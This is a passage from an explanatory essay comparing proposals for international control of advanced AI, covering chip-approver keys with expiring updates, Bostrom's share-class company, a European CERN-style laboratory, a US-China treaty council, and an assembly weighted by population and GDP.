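A vote that could override a major state has the advantage of letting the others restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might accept this if they were unsure enough about which of them would be outvoted. The United States and China can already guess which would be outvoted, which makes the approver system more likely. The main drawback of that system is that the approver most willing to take risks sets the limit on how strict the rules can be. Smaller states could act together as one approver, but they would then need their own voting rule.

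In most organisations, a veto leaves the existing rules in force. Under this proposal, a veto could shut down the chips, because each update would expire after a fixed period, for example three months, and chips without a new one would stop working. Expiry would force everyone to adopt stricter rules once the approvers had agreed on them, but it would also let any approver threaten to disable the world's AI chips by vetoing the next update. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could carry out the threat with little harm to itself.

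Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the existing rules, but it is hard to choose how many should have to sign. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. If an extension needed a majority of three approvers, two of them could refuse to sign until the third gave in to their demands. Another solution is a permanent set of basic rules that would allow most ordinary uses of AI when an update expired, but not research on more advanced systems. Losing a vote would then be less dangerous, so states might accept a k-of-n system more readily. Aarne and Petrie think that permanent basic rules would be technically difficult at first, and that major states would still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

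Manufacturers would set the approvers' cryptographic keys when assembling each chip, so changing the approvers might require new hardware. The scheme also depends on tracking older chips that lack the controls. Aarne and Petrie expect some to escape tracking but think they would be too few to train the most powerful models. This limit becomes less reassuring as developers learn to do more with less compute.

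### Control through shares in a company

Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States. Investors from all over the world could buy shares, including governments, even rivals of the host. The plan would not use a new treaty organisation, at least at first. It is close to how AI development already works, and he considers it quicker to set up than a joint project between governments.

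Shares would determine control, but not necessarily in proportion to the money invested. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. A company might have 900,000 class A shares, 99,000 class B shares and 1,000 class C shares, all with the same right to profits. The class C shares would then earn 0.1 percent of the profits but carry about 35 percent of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority.

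Bostrom suggests that only citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI might be allowed to buy class B and C shares. Any one foreign country's holding might also be limited to about 20 percent. In the same example, a country that held 20 percent of the shares, all in class A, would have only 7 percent of the votes.

The host government could block any product or line of research by law, whatever the shareholders wanted. Bostrom calls this a dual veto, because a project would need the approval of both the company and its host. The company's data centres could run only while enough countries kept sending them coded messages, to discourage the host from seizing the company. In his example, any two thirds of the countries could stop the machines. With nine countries, six would be needed to stop them, whereas four could keep the weights locked in MacAskill's plan. Bostrom's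 version therefore makes the company's work harder to interrupt but gives a minority of partners less protection.

Owners could sell their shares without a treaty amendment, so a country that grew richer could buy more votes without the long negotiations that have delayed reform at the IMF. But holders of class C shares could keep their control as long as they refused to sell.

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less in a project owned by one government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. It would be 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Governments and charities could also buy shares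 on behalf of the poor. The comparison is less favourable for control, because unequal share classes and the host's veto would make control more concentrated than ownership.

According to the LessWrong summary *open global investment comparisons and critique*, Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for having made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that societies do not usually confiscate the gains of people who followed the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large profits more heavily.

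It is more doubtful that a rival state could rely on its shares. Bostrom points out that the US Constitution protects the property of foreigners as well as Americans, whereas Congress can override a treaty with a later law. But he also notes that the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during national security crises, when a rival would most want to use its votes. He accepts that countries such as China would not give up their own projects for shares today, but he thinks that owning some shares might make them race less urgently.

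### A European laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a laboratory that governments would control and companies could only advise. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Its founders would include EU countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

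Petropoulos and colleagues propose an institution named after CERN but without its equal votes. Each country's voting power could depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Decisions about expansion could need separate supermajorities of all full members and of the founders. The exact numbers are left to negotiation. For example, if 30 members shared half of the votes equally and the other half followed investment, a country that provided 20 percent of the money would have 11.7 percent of the votes and could not block a two-thirds decision without allies. A representative of the European Commission might break ties, but ties would be rare with weighted votes and would not matter for decisions that need a supermajority.

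Petropoulos and colleagues worry most that, under government control, members will favour projects that help their own industries. They would therefore confine the board to high-level strategy and leave daily decisions to the laboratory's director. Countries could also join as partial members, which would pay less, have no vote and work only on less sensitive research. A member that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the laboratory's mission could lose its vote. This rule would make it harder to abuse the power to block decisions, but a majority might also treat honest opposition as obstruction.

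Neither the United States nor China would belong to the laboratory. Its rules could give smaller countries a share of control over a competitor to American and Chinese companies, but could not limit what those companies build.

### A treaty run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that countries stop developing AI that could far surpass humans until they know how to develop it safely. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would therefore contribute mainly by limiting their own AI development, which would require the most from the United States and China.

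These two countries would initially make up the treaty's Executive Council. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the system. Both governments would have to agree to every Council decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could invite other treaty members to its debates, but they would have no vote. Council members alone would fund the regular budget.

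Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects actual power, since no agreement would work without both countries. They also want few vetoes, so that members can change the rules quickly as AI develops. Other powerful states could negotiate for a place on the Council, but under the consensus rule each new member would add another veto. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA board that oversees nuclear inspections, but the resemblance is slight because that board is far larger and gives no member a veto.

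The consensus rule helps keep a ban in place, because neither government could loosen the limits without the other, but it also makes the limits harder to tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit in three years could match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. The treaty would restrict research to slow this progress, and the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

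Inspections are the weakest point. The Council would have to approve challenge inspections, which members request when they suspect a violation. As written, the consensus rule would let China or the United States block an inspection of its own data centres. Each would still use its intelligence services to watch the other, but most countries have no comparable means of checking either. Excluding the accused country from the vote would not help while the Council had only two members, because the accuser would then decide alone. This is a good reason to add members or to let the technical body order inspections.

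Critics could also object that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that members could abuse the system but consider the present course more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They expect most other countries to join once they understand the risks, with the help of security guarantees, access to AI for permitted uses and, if necessary, sanctions.

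The campaign proposal *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* would have an assembly write the rules, with votes initially weighted by population and GDP. If population and GDP counted equally, China would have about 17 percent of the votes, the United States 15 and India 11. The United States and China together would have 32 percent, slightly less than they would need to block a decision requiring a two-thirds majority. Other countries would have much more control than under the two-member Council, but the United States and China, the two governments whose restraint matters most, would have little reason to accept this rule.
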